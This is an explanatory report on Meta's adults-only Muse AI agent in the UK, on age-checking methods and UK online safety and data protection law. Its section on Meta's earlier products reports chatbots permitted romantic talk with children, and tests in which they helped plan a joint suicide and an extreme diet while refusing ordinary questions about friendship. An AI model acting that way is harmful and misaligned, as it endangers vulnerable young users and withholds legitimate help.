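# The 18+ age limit on Meta's Muse AI agent in the UK

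## What Muse does and how online services check age

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. An AI agent answers questions and also carries out tasks for its user in apps and on websites. Muse can send email, book travel and pay for goods. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026 and in the UK on 24 November. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reported that only people aged 18 and over may use it in the UK. Meta had set the same limit for the US launch, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026).

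Online services enforce adults-only rules with age checks that range from a box anyone can tick to a comparison between the user's face and a passport photograph. A determined 15-year-old will get past some of these checks far more easily than others. How much that matters depends on what the product can do.

### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot can help a user word a reply to a colleague's email, but the user then has to copy the text and send it. According to ABC News, an agent can in theory handle the whole exchange by receiving the email, working out a likely reply and sending it.

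Both kinds of product use a large language model, the type of AI that produces text in response to text. An agent connects the model to tools such as a web browser or an email account. The user describes the result they want, and the model chooses a first step, such as opening a page. It then uses what comes back to choose the next step, and continues until it has completed the task or needs something from the user.

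Muse runs on a model called Muse Spark. Meta AI, the general chatbot in Meta's apps, is a separate product with its own age rules.

### What Muse can reach

Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a software-based computer hosted on a larger one in a data centre. Meta's US launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, describes a machine that other users' agents cannot reach, with its own browser and secure storage for the user's data and passwords. The machine is in Meta's cloud, so Muse keeps working after the user closes the app. The agent also has a file system and can write code for a task, according to PPC Land's *meta puts an ai agent that buys things inside whatsapp us only*, which drew on Meta's design and safety documents.

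Users choose which accounts to connect to Muse. Permission to read email is separate from permission to send it, and users can limit a permission to a single task or a set period. Social Media Today reported that Muse also connects to the user's Facebook and Instagram profiles for context. Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online* called it an obvious trade-off that Muse needs access to a great deal of someone's digital life to be really useful.

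Muse also remembers what it learns. In Meta's example, Muse turns a recipe the user saved on Instagram into a shopping list for a dinner party, taking into account the guests' dietary restrictions, which the user had once mentioned. Users can tell Muse to forget particular things, and they can open and edit its memory files. Muse may also send unrequested suggestions.

People can use Muse through its iPhone and Android apps, on the website muse.ai, or by messaging it in WhatsApp. Meta could ask for a user's age at each of these points. Muse is free for ordinary use, so price doesn't prevent a teenager from trying it. Heavier users can pay for a subscription, which costs $20 or $100 a month in the US.

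### Approvals and payments

A second program, which Meta calls Sentinel, runs separately from Muse on the same virtual machine. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, Muse proposes an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. Ordinary browsing doesn't need the user's approval. Before a sensitive or hard-to-undo action, such as sending an email or buying something, the user sees a card with buttons to accept or reject it. In the UK, every purchase needs its own approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method. Users can also watch the browser as it works, take it over or stop the task, and a log records what Muse has done.

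Meta chose not to make Muse ask for approval at every small step. Its executives told Axios that people who are asked that often may start to approve requests by reflex, which would undermine the protection. The choice is reasonable, but it makes the protection depend more on the remaining requests and on the judgement of whoever answers them. An approval shows that someone with access to the account agreed to the action, but not who that person was or how old they were.

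Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, once the user connects a Link account. When an order is ready, the user sees the total in the chat and approves it. If the shop accepts Link, as more than a million do by Stripe's count, Muse then checks out with the payment method saved in the wallet. For other shops, Link issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase. Muse never receives the underlying card details in either case. Stripe describes this process for US consumers, but GeekRadar reported that Meta also supports Link in the UK, along with Shop Pay, the equivalent service from the shopping platform Shopify.

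These arrangements protect the card but do much less to protect the buyer from a bad order. As GeekRadar pointed out, an order for shoes can have the right price but the wrong size. A saved card is also not good evidence that the buyer is an adult, since UK banks issue debit cards to children.

### Why age matters more for an agent

Suppose someone in Leeds wants to spend a weekend in Edinburgh with friends. A chatbot would suggest trains and hotels, and the person would visit the websites and book. Muse could do most of the remaining work. With permission to read email, it could find the dates the friends had proposed. It could compare fares in its browser, fill in the passenger details and ask the person to approve the order. After paying, it could ask to email the plan to everyone. Meta named Trainline and easyJet among its partners for the UK launch, but Muse doesn't work with every partner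 in the same way. Some partners let customers link their accounts so that Muse can retrieve a booking, while with others Muse uses the website.

If the person in Leeds is 14, the chatbot has given a child some travel advice. The agent has done a good deal more.

Muse reads private messages, including those other people have sent to the user, and a child may not understand what it means to give software access to a whole inbox. *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says the ICO had been clear with Meta before the launch that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their personal data. That requirement is hard to meet even when every user is an adult.

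The agent has also spent money, quite possibly a parent's. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* observed that software that can complete a purchase can also complete the wrong one, quickly and with a saved card. Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights campaign group, warned more broadly in a statement quoted by Fast Company Middle East that such systems could damage someone's reputation, leak medical information or empty a bank account with little input from users. Bogen was speaking of users in general. The case for treating children differently is that Meta's main safeguard relies on the user noticing when something is wrong, and children have less experience to help them do that.

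Travel sites normally require buyers to accept terms before paying, and some also require them to confirm that they are adults. Meta says in its announcement that Muse can fill out forms and negotiate for its user, but does not explain how it handles such checkboxes. To complete a booking, an agent would have to tick them itself or leave them to the user. If it ticks them, it accepts an agreement on behalf of someone who may never have seen it. This is a bigger problem if the user is a child, because under English law most contracts do not bind a person under 18.

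Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who inspected Muse's code, found that one of its three checkout routes uses an automated browser to type card details into the shop's ordinary form, PPC Land reported. The shop would have trouble telling that an agent had placed the order, let alone that a child had asked for it. An age check before someone can use Muse therefore replaces some of the checks that shops and booking sites would otherwise do themselves.

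None of this makes 18 the only defensible age limit. Many 17-year-olds in the UK have bank accounts and travel alone, and the approval card would save teenagers from some mistakes, as it would adults. Chatbots also pose risks to children, mainly through what they write, and Muse shares those risks because people talk to it in the same way. Muse's actions also have consequences outside the conversation.

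### Three ways to check age

Age assurance means any method of finding out a user's age, or whether the user has reached a given age. A service with an 18+ limit only needs to know whether the user is at least 18, so it doesn't need a date of birth if it can check this reliably another way.

**Self-declaration** means that the user states an age, usually by entering a date of birth on a sign-up page, and nothing confirms it. This method costs almost nothing, collects little data, and stops children who answer honestly, but a 14-year-old who knows the limit can enter an earlier year. Ofcom, the UK regulator for online safety, does not accept self-declaration as "highly effective", the standard it applies where the law requires services to keep children out.

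**Age verification** confirms the user's age from a reliable record. A user might photograph a passport and take a selfie, and software then compares the two faces and reads the date of birth. A bank can also confirm that its customer is over 18 without sharing anything else. Verification is the most reliable of the three methods, but some adults have no passport or driving licence, and others will not want to send one to a technology company. A check that reads the document without matching it to a face will also let through a child who uses a parent's document.

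**Age estimation** infers a user's likely age from indirect signs. In the most familiar version, the user takes a selfie and software estimates their age from their face. Other versions use the user's behaviour on an account, or records of where their email address has been used before. An address with a long history at a mortgage lender, for example, probably belongs to an adult.

Age estimates have a margin of error. Suppose the software is usually accurate to within three years. If the service requires an estimated age of at least 18, a 16-year-old whose face the software estimates at 19 gets in. Raising the minimum to 21 keeps that teenager out, but it also blocks a 19-year-old whose age the software estimates correctly, who then has to prove it another way, probably with a document. A higher minimum therefore keeps out more children but inconveniences more young adults. Better software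 reduces this problem without eliminating it.

Services often combine these methods, so "we check age" can mean very different things. For example, a company may accept a typed date of birth at first, estimate the user's age in the background, and ask for a document only if the estimate doesn't match that date.

### Where the check can sit

The service itself can run the check when someone signs up. This gives it the most control and means people have to prove their age again for each new service they join.

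A second possibility is the account provider, the company behind the account a person uses to sign in. A new product that accepts an existing account can rely on the age already recorded for that account. This is quick, but any error in the old record carries over. Someone who entered a false year of birth at 11 to open a social media account may appear to be an adult at 16.

App stores can also check age. Apple and Google hold age information for many of the people who use their stores, and a store can stop a child from downloading an adult-rated app or tell the app which age band the user is in. Parents may find this the simplest option, since they can set it up once for the whole phone. However, the store's checks don't cover people who use Muse in a web browser or message it in an app they already have, because neither requires a new download.

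An age check normally happens once, wherever it takes place, and the account stays open afterwards. If a parent passes the check on a shared tablet, anyone else who picks up the tablet can use the account. A child who does this with a chatbot can have a conversation with it, but Muse may already have access to the parent's inbox and a way to pay.

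## UK rules on children and AI chatbots before Muse arrived, 2023 to November 2026

Two sets of UK rules govern how online services treat children. The Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces, covers illegal and harmful content. Data protection law, which the ICO enforces, covers how companies handle personal data, and the ICO's Children's Code explains what that law requires for under-18s. Neither set of rules generally limits AI chatbots to adults. During 2026 the government announced new restrictions on chatbots and on social media for younger teenagers, but none was in force when Muse reached the UK on 24 November.

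### What the Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023 and has taken effect in stages. In a House of Commons Library briefing, *The Online Safety Act* (2026), Woodhouse dates the illegal content duties from March 2025 and the age assurance duties from the end of July 2025, and expects full implementation by mid-2027. The Act sets broad duties and leaves Ofcom to write the detailed codes and guidance, with a consultation on each. The lawyer Graham Smith argued in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026) that a scheme needing dozens of such documents was always likely to take years.

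The *Online Safety Act 2023* covers three kinds of service. One is the user-to-user service, which section 3 defines as a service on which a person may encounter content that another user has created, uploaded or shared there. Social media, forums, dating apps and messaging apps all count. A service qualifies even if sharing is not its main purpose and even if nobody has used the sharing feature yet.

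A search service, such as Google or Bing, lets people search more than one website or database, so a search box that covers a single shop's stock does not count. The Act also applies to companies that publish pornography themselves, rather than hosting users' uploads.

A foreign company has the same duties as a British one if its service has a significant number of UK users or the UK is one of its target markets. Exempt services include those on which users can communicate only by email or text message, and tools that a business provides for its own staff.

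### How Ofcom fitted chatbots into the Act

The Act has no category for AI chatbots. Ofcom explained where they might belong in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* of 8 November 2024. The letter cited the case of a US teenager who died after becoming attached to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Ofcom was also responding to chatbots that acted as "virtual clones" of individuals, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Online Safety Act* (2024).

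Ofcom's letter described the chatbots that already met the existing definitions and created no new duties. Another law firm, Gordons, listed the user-to-user cases in *Chatbots and the Online Safety Act* (2024). A service is covered if people can share a chatbot's output with other users, for instance in a group chat, or make their own chatbots for others to use. An AI-generated picture that someone posts on a social network is user content, just as a photograph would be.

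The Jersey Evening Post reported in *Ofcom warns online platforms over generative AI tools* that Ofcom treated generative AI tools as search services if they can search more than one website or database. A company whose chatbot produces pornographic images, video or audio must use highly effective age assurance to keep children from accessing them.

This left a gap, which Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) described a year later. A chatbot is outside the Act if it meets all three of these conditions: people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it doesn't search several websites or databases when it answers, and it cannot generate pornography.

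A companion app might let a teenager talk to one invented character, with replies that come entirely from the underlying model, while blocking pornography and offering no way to share a conversation. Ofcom would have no power under the Act to intervene, even if the character encouraged the teenager to self-harm. Adding web search would make the app a search service, and adding a group chat would make it a user-to-user service. Neither feature has much to do with the danger, which comes from the private conversation.

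The government's position in July 2026 was that the Act already covered most of the chatbots that children use most, which would limit how many children the gap affected. This is plausible, because popular chatbots tend to have web search or a way to share results. But the duties on search services concern what people encounter in or through search results. It is less clear how far they extend to an answer that a model composes without searching, so some conversations may be hard to regulate even when the Act covers the chatbot.

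### The children's access assessment

Under the Online Safety Act, a company that runs a user-to-user or search service must decide whether children, defined as anyone under 18, are likely to use it. The Act calls this decision a children's access assessment. If children are likely to use the service, the company must take specific steps to protect them, as well as dealing with illegal content for all users.

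Under section 35 of the Act, the provider first asks whether it is possible for children to access the service or a part of it. The provider may answer no only if it uses age verification or age estimation and, as a result, children are "not normally able" to get in. The word "normally" allows for the occasional child who gets past a good check. A service that only asks for a date of birth can't answer no, because section 230 provides that self-declaration alone is neither age verification nor age estimation.

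If children can access the service, the provider next considers the Act's child user condition. A service meets this condition if a significant number of its users are children, or if it is of a kind likely to attract a significant number of them. Even a small number can be significant if it is a large share of the service's UK users. Ofcom has not set a threshold. When assessing actual use, providers must rely on evidence of who uses the service, regardless of who was supposed to use it.

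A forum for home brewers might admit only adults under its terms and ask new members to tick a box. The forum can't conclude from the tick box that children have no access, so it has to look at who its members are. It may well find hardly any children and nothing about home brewing that would attract them, and it could then reasonably conclude that children are unlikely to use it. The adults-only terms don't affect the outcome, so a video app full of gaming clips could have the same terms and tick box and reach the opposite conclusion.

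Providers must record the result of their children's access assessment, whatever it is. A provider that relies on highly effective age assurance can just record that conclusion, according to Ofcom's *Children's access assessment duties under the Online Safety Act*. One that relies on the child user condition must also record the steps it took and the detailed evidence it used. Ofcom thinks most services without highly effective age assurance will have to comply with the children's duties, so it evidently expects few to succeed by relying on the child user condition.

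Existing services had to finish their first assessment by 16 April 2025, and a service that comes under the Act later has three months. Under section 36, a provider that has found children unlikely to use its service must repeat the assessment at least once a year. It must also repeat it before making any significant change to the service's design or operation, and when there is evidence that its age checks have become less effective or that many more children have started to use the service. If a provider never carries out its first assessment, section 37 treats the service as likely to be accessed by children. Ofcom can also make that finding after an investigation.

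Ofcom's *Children's Access Assessments Guidance* explains that the provider of a service children are likely to use must assess the risks to children and take measures against them. The strictest rules are for what the Act calls primary priority content, which means pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. User-to-user services must prevent children of any age from encountering it. They must also protect children in the age groups at risk from other harmful material, such as bullying and content that encourages serious violence. Search services have parallel duties to minimise the risk.

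A service can therefore comply with the Act either by admitting under-18s and protecting them or by excluding them with effective age checks. Declaring a service adults-only without such checks doesn't exempt the provider from the children's duties.

### What Ofcom accepts as highly effective

Ofcom published its guidance on highly effective age assurance in January 2025. It sets no minimum accuracy rate. A provider has to show that its whole process, including whatever happens after a failed or borderline check, meets four criteria:

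- Technical accuracy, meaning that the method determines age correctly under test conditions.
- Robustness, meaning that it also works in the conditions of real use, including when children try simple ways to get round it.
- Reliability, meaning that it gives consistent results and draws on trustworthy evidence.
- Fairness, meaning that it avoids or minimises bias, for example higher error rates for people with darker skin.

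Ofcom also expects providers to consider whether people of different abilities can easily use an age-check method, and whether different age-check systems can work together.

The guidance names seven methods that can meet the standard. Four are the photo ID, face, email and bank checks described earlier. A provider may also check for a credit card, which UK lenders issue only to adults, or ask a mobile network whether the customer has removed the filter that blocks adult content by default. The seventh is a digital identity service, which lets a person prove their age once and then share only the fact that they are over 18. Providers can use other methods that meet the criteria, but even a listed method can fail if the provider implements it badly.

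Besides self-declaration, Ofcom rejects payment methods that under-18s can have, such as debit cards. It also rejects relying only on terms of service that prohibit children from using the service. A 2026 finding by the children's charity Internet Matters supports the rejection of self-declaration: false birth dates were the most common way for children to get past age checks, and 13% of 9- to 16-year-olds had used one.

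Companies that publish pornography must meet the standard. So must user-to-user services where children could find primary priority content, unless their terms prohibit that content for all users. Ofcom's codes recommend the standard for some other services, including some that carry a substantial risk of children encountering violent or abusive material. A company can depart from the codes if it complies with the underlying duty in another way.

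Other services, such as search services and forums that prohibit the most harmful material, may rely on a typed date of birth if they then meet the Act's requirements for children who may be using them. The Act imposed no age-assurance duty on chatbots that fell into the gap in its coverage. Their owners could set a minimum age of 18 as a business decision, but Ofcom had no power to make them enforce it.

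### The Children's Code and adults-only services

Data protection law did cover those chatbots. The Children's Code has applied since September 2020, and the ICO gave companies a year to adapt. It covers most commercial online services that process personal data and that under-18s are likely to use, whether or not users can share content or search the web. Its 15 standards include collecting as little data as possible, setting privacy to high by default and assessing the risks to children before a service launches. The ICO and the courts take the code into account when they apply the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, but breaching the code is not in itself unlawful.

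*The Online Safety Act* (2023), a legal comparison published by the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation soon after the Act passed, noted that the Act and the ICO's children's code both treat everyone under 18 as a child and require services to find out whether children are likely to use them. As with the Act, an adults-only label does not exempt a service from the code. The ICO made clear in 2022 that services aimed at adults must follow the code if children are likely to use them. In 2023 it published the factors to consider, including evidence of children among existing users, whether the content or design appeals to children, and whether children use similar services.

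A company that doesn't want children on its service can focus on keeping them out, and the code no longer applies if it succeeds. Otherwise, it must follow the code for the children who get in.

The code is more flexible than the Act about how a company establishes age. How certain the company must be depends on the risk its use of data creates for children. Self-declaration may be enough for a low-risk service, but a service that profiles its users or handles sensitive information needs a more reliable method. A company that can't establish age with enough certainty may instead give every user the protections the code requires for children, though few companies that depend on personal data are likely to want to.

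The ICO applied these rules to a chatbot in October 2023, when it issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap, the owner of Snapchat. The ICO was concerned that Snap had not properly assessed the risks its My AI chatbot posed to users aged 13 to 17. Snap revised its assessment, and the ICO closed the case in 2024 without a penalty.

The ICO has fined companies that set a minimum age but did little to enforce it. In April 2023 it fined TikTok £12.7 million, partly because TikTok had let large numbers of under-13s use the app against its own rules. In February 2026 it fined MediaLab, the owner of the image-sharing site Imgur, about £250,000 for processing children's data without any age checks. Later that month it fined Reddit more than £14 million. Reddit's terms prohibited under-13s, but for years the company had no reliable way to identify them, so it had no lawful basis for using their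 data. Reddit had begun asking users their age when they opened an account, but the ICO warned that such declarations were easy to bypass. Reddit said it would appeal.

These cases concerned children under 13, who need a parent's approval to consent to most online services using their data. None of the three services was for adults only. The cases show that the ICO will penalise a company that sets a minimum age in its terms but does little to enforce it. They don't settle how strong an age check the ICO would expect from a service with a minimum age of 18.

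### The new measures of 2026

In 2026 the government sought to bring the remaining chatbots under the Online Safety Act and to restrict what under-16s can do online. Both changes depended on regulations, which are detailed rules that ministers make using powers given to them by an Act of Parliament. Ministers had obtained the powers by the end of April but had not used them by 24 November.

| Measure | Legal route | Position on 24 November 2026 |
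|---|---|---|
| Illegal-content duties for chatbots outside the Act | Regulations under a power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 | No regulations. A consultation opened on 8 December |
| Minimum age of 16 for social media accounts | Regulations under section 214A of the Online Safety Act, which the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 inserted | Regulations not yet before Parliament. Ministers laid them on 8 December, to apply from 26 May 2027 |
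| Limits on livestreaming and contact with strangers for under-16s | Further regulations | Announced in June. Due before Parliament by May 2027 |
| Sexualised chatbots and chatbot features for over-18s only | Further regulations | Announced in June. No regulations before Parliament |
| Regular breaks for under-18s who use chatbots | Further regulations | Announced in July. No regulations before Parliament |

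#### Chatbots

The immediate cause was Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users had prompted it to make sexualised images of real people. Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X, where such images were circulating, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. On 16 February 2026 the government announced that it would close this loophole, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised to make all chatbot providers "abide by illegal content duties", the German broadcaster DW reported.

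The House of Lords went further on 18 March, voting to amend the Crime and Policing Bill to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produced certain kinds of content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* predicted that the government would resist, because ministers preferred to extend Ofcom's regime. The bill became law on 29 April, and MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) described chatbots as "set to be" brought under the illegal-content rules. The Act gave ministers a power to extend those rules but did not itself extend them.

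The gap was still open seven months later, when the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* on 8 December 2026. The department is consulting on which services the new duties should cover and what those services should have to do. The consultation covers text chatbots, image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. It closes on 26 January 2027, and the department plans to lay regulations later that year. Providers would then have to assess how likely their service is to generate illegal content, and reduce that likelihood. Ofcom could fine providers that failed to do so up to £18 million or 10% of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

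These proposals concern illegal content, which the Act treats as a danger to users of all ages. On their own, they would not require the provider of a one-to-one chatbot to carry out a children's access assessment or check anyone's age.

The government dealt with children's use of chatbots separately, in a national consultation opened on 2 March. *Growing up in the online world* (2026), a progress statement published in June by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), drew on more than 116,000 responses. Over 90% of the parents who responded supported a minimum age for chatbots, as did 66% of the children. People who answer a consultation on online harm are probably more worried about it than most, but the margin is large.

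Ministers nevertheless decided against a general minimum age. They proposed to keep under-18s away from chatbots whose main purpose is to provide sexual relationships. Children would still be able to use general-purpose chatbots, and users would have to prove they were adults only for features that allow sexually explicit interaction. The department cited benefits that children and parents had described, such as help with learning and finding information. A 15-year-old who took part said AI explained maths questions when a teacher hadn't explained them properly.

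A general ban would also have affected many children. Eight in ten UK children now use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published the day Muse launched in the UK. An adults-only limit on a general-purpose AI product is stricter than anything the government had proposed for general-purpose chatbots.

In July, the department added to the plan in the government's full response to the consultation, DSIT's *Growing up in the online world* (2026). It promised to make chatbots introduce regular breaks for under-18s, because some children were becoming emotionally attached to the chatbots. Experts would advise on the length and frequency of the breaks. Chatbots that businesses typically use for customer service would be exempt. The department also said it might ban children from certain chatbots that give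 harmful mental health advice, if other safeguards proved insufficient.

A rule about breaks for under-18s can work only if the provider can tell which users are under 18. The response left it to later regulations to define which chatbots the rule covers. Depending on how ministers write those definitions, providers of general-purpose chatbots may have to estimate the ages of far more users than the promise not to age-gate these chatbots suggests.

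#### Under-16s and social media

The power to restrict children's use of online services comes from the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, which also became law at the end of April. In early June, Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) said the Act paved the way for a possible ban. On 15 June, DSIT's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026) confirmed that the government would stop social media companies from offering their services to under-16s. Both Houses of Parliament must approve regulations made under this power, so the announcement did not itself change the law.

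Responsibility for the policy had moved to DCMS by September, when the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, updated Parliament on the next steps. DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026), written for families, told parents and children they did not need to do anything yet. It listed Facebook and Instagram among the platforms that Australia's equivalent ban had covered, and said the government did not intend to include messaging services such as WhatsApp.

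The scope of the ban was still changing in November. On 2 November, a DCMS minister told MPs that it would cover platforms that exist for online interaction, let users post material and have an algorithm. A week later, Smith noted that Nandy had suggested it might extend to online marketplaces with a messaging function.

DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026) explains that the regulations ministers finally laid have a more detailed test. A platform is covered if users can view other users' content and it has an infinite feed. It is also covered if it has both a prominent way to interact with other users and features that encourage people to keep going, such as visible likes or recommendation algorithms. Ofcom will publish the list of services in May 2027, and the government expects it to include Facebook, Instagram, Threads, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and several others. Smalley's *UK unveils rules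 to ban children under 16 from social media* (2026) reported that Parliament is expected to approve the regulations.

The platforms on the list will have to use highly effective age checks at 16, extending a standard Ofcom already applies at 18. Checking whether someone is 16 is harder than checking whether they are 18, because most of Ofcom's accepted methods were designed to recognise adults, and a 16-year-old has no credit card and often no photo ID. Ministers asked Ofcom to work out by October what highly effective checks would look like at 16. They expect that many adults will not need a new check, for instance because their account is more than 16 years old or has a credit card attached.

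## Meta's age limits for its AI products before Muse, 2025 to August 2026

In 2025 the minimum age for using Meta's AI products was 13, and it still is for Meta AI, the company's general chatbot. Over the following year Meta first promised parents more control over AI characters, the chatbots with invented personalities on its apps, and then withdrew the characters from under-18s. Because some teenagers give a false date of birth, Meta also used software that tries to identify teenage users.

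### What teenagers could use

Teenagers did not have to look for Meta AI because Meta had built it into Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. On Instagram, it appeared in users' direct messages alongside conversations with friends. Meta also offers it as a separate app and on a website. According to Internet Matters' *What is Meta AI?*, a guide for UK parents, people can use the website without an account by typing in a year of birth, which Meta does not check.

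The AI characters included some made by Meta, such as "Big sis Billie", and some made by users. Others spoke with the voices of celebrities, including the actor John Cena. British teenagers had fewer ways to make their own characters, because Meta had not yet released its character-making tool, AI Studio, in the UK when Internet Matters wrote its guide.

### The leaked guidelines

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out which chatbot responses staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. It allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child but prohibited some sexual descriptions of children under 13. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

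Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said the examples were wrong and inconsistent with the company's policies, and conceded that enforcement had been uneven. The list of approvals makes it hard to treat the passages as one employee's mistake. But the document shows only what Meta permitted, not how often the chatbots had such conversations.

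Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation the next day and asked Meta who had approved the rules. Later in August, 44 US attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies, warning that they would hold the companies responsible for harm to children. On 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta, to explain how they tested companion chatbots and limited children's use of them. The FTC issued the order under its power to study an industry, so it did not accuse Meta of breaking the law.

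At the end of August Meta said it was training its chatbots not to talk to teenagers about self-harm, suicide or eating disorders, and not to have inappropriate romantic conversations with them. It also restricted teenagers to a smaller group of characters. Meta described these as interim measures.

### Common Sense Media's tests

Common Sense Media (2025), a US organisation that advises families on media and technology, published its own tests of Meta AI on 28 August, two weeks after the Reuters report. Its testers opened accounts that gave teenage ages and used them on Instagram, Facebook, WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. They talked to both the general assistant and AI characters, covering a standard list of sensitive subjects and posing as teenagers with particular problems.

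The full assessment, Common Sense Media's *Meta AI*, records serious failures on every platform. Testers who said they were harming themselves sometimes got no crisis information. The chatbots helped plan a joint suicide and an extreme diet, and joined in role play about taking drugs. One character told a tester it had seen her in the school hallway. Filters for sexual content worked much better than before Meta's earlier fixes, but some explicit role play still got through.

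The memory feature made some of this worse. In one long conversation, a tester said that she loved her sister and liked history lessons, and also talked about losing weight. Meta AI stored the details about her weight and hunger but not the rest, and brought up her weight loss again in later chats.

Common Sense Media also found that the chatbots refused to help with ordinary questions about friendship and growing up. It credited Meta AI with some supportive answers on sexual orientation and gender identity, and said crisis information sometimes appeared.

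In Common Sense Media's tests, the safeguards failed on accounts with a teenager's age on record, so better age detection would not have prevented those failures. The tests don't show how often a typical 14-year-old would receive such answers, because the testers were trying to provoke failures and Common Sense Media calls the failures regular without giving a rate.

Common Sense Media concluded that nobody under 18 should use Meta AI, as an assistant or a companion, and urged Meta to block teenagers until it had rebuilt the system. Meta kept the minimum age for Meta AI at 13, and a year later it set the minimum age for Muse at 18.

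### Parental controls, then no AI characters

On 17 October, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced new parental controls in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025). Parents would be able to turn off their teenager's one-to-one chats with AI characters, or block particular characters. Parents would also see the topics their teenager discussed with the characters and with Meta AI. Meta planned to introduce the controls first on Instagram, in early 2026, in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia.

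Parents could not turn off Meta AI itself. Mosseri and Wang defended this, saying the assistant offers useful information and help with learning, with protections suited to the user's age. They said Meta had designed its AI to avoid answers that would feel out of place in a film for viewers aged 13 and over. After an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, the US film industry body, Meta later added a note saying the association had neither worked on these settings nor endorsed them.

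The controls addressed one of Common Sense Media's complaints, that parents could not monitor or block the conversations, but not its finding that the assistant was as unsafe for teenagers as the characters. They also relied on parents to act, and according to Common Sense Media, many parents did not realise that their children could talk to AI companions.

On 23 January 2026, before delivering the new parental controls, Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide in the coming weeks. The pause applied to users who had given a teenage birthday and to those who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software flagged as suspected teenagers. Meta said it was building a new version of the characters and that the parental controls would apply to that version.

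Social Media Today was sceptical of Meta's explanation. It suggested that further concerns had come up and that executives were thinking about the FTC inquiry, but offered no evidence of a new incident. Meta's explanation is still incomplete, because adults kept the existing characters while the company worked on the replacement, and rebuilding a product doesn't normally require withdrawing the old one from a single age group. Social Media Today also argued that if the characters were risky for teenagers, they were probably risky for adults too, and asked why Meta had not paused them for everyone.

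Teenagers can still use Meta AI from the age of 13. Meta described the pause on AI characters as temporary, and there is no clear public sign that it has ended. However, Internet Matters tells parents they can disable chats with AI characters, a setting that matters only where teenagers have access to them. The charity also says parents can now see the general topics their child discusses, such as school or wellbeing, but not what the child typed.

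### How Meta looks for teenagers

Meta puts users it knows to be 13 to 17 into Teen Accounts, which are private by default and limit who can contact the user and what the user sees. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. A teenager who enters an adult birth date avoids these restrictions unless Meta detects the false age.

Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026), published on 5 May, describes software that scans posts, comments, captions and profile descriptions for clues to a user's age, such as a birthday celebration or a mention of a school year. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta's $18 billion settlement bets on AI*, the software also considers which posts a user likes or lingers on, who their friends are and when they log in. Login times can be a clue because someone who is regularly offline during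 school hours may well be at school.

In some countries the software also examines photos and videos, mainly to find children under 13. Meta gave height and bone structure as examples of what the software looks for, which led to questions about whether this was facial recognition. In a correction of 31 July, Meta said the system uses no biometric data and does not identify the person in a picture. It looks for general visual patterns that suggest someone is underage.

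The consequences depend on the age the software suspects:

- If it suspects that the user is 13 to 17, Meta moves the account into Teen Account settings, whatever birthday the user gave.
- If it suspects that the user is under 13, Meta deactivates the account and deletes it unless the user proves their age.

A user who tries to change their birthday from under 18 to over 18 must prove their age. Meta accepts an identity document or a facial age estimate by Yoti, a British age-checking company. Meta promises to delete identity documents within 30 days. An adult whom the software mistakes for a teenager may have to go through the same check to regain the adult settings.

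On 29 April 2026, less than a week before Meta's post, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram were breaching the EU's Digital Services Act by failing to keep out under-13s. According to PPC Land (2026), the timing of Meta's post was no coincidence. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Meta argues that the law should require app stores to verify users' ages and pass the result to apps, and cites support from 88% of US parents. Such a law would move much of the cost and the blame from Meta to Apple and Google.

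### The 2026 settlement

On 26 August 2026 Meta settled claims by nearly every US state that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to hook young people and had damaged their mental health. A trial of four states' claims had begun in California the week before. Meta would pay up to $18 billion over ten years to 48 states, according to Ortutay, Chan and Huamani's *META REACHES $18B SETTLEMENT WITH STATES*. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) gave slightly lower figures for both. Meta will pay the full amount only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims* (2026).

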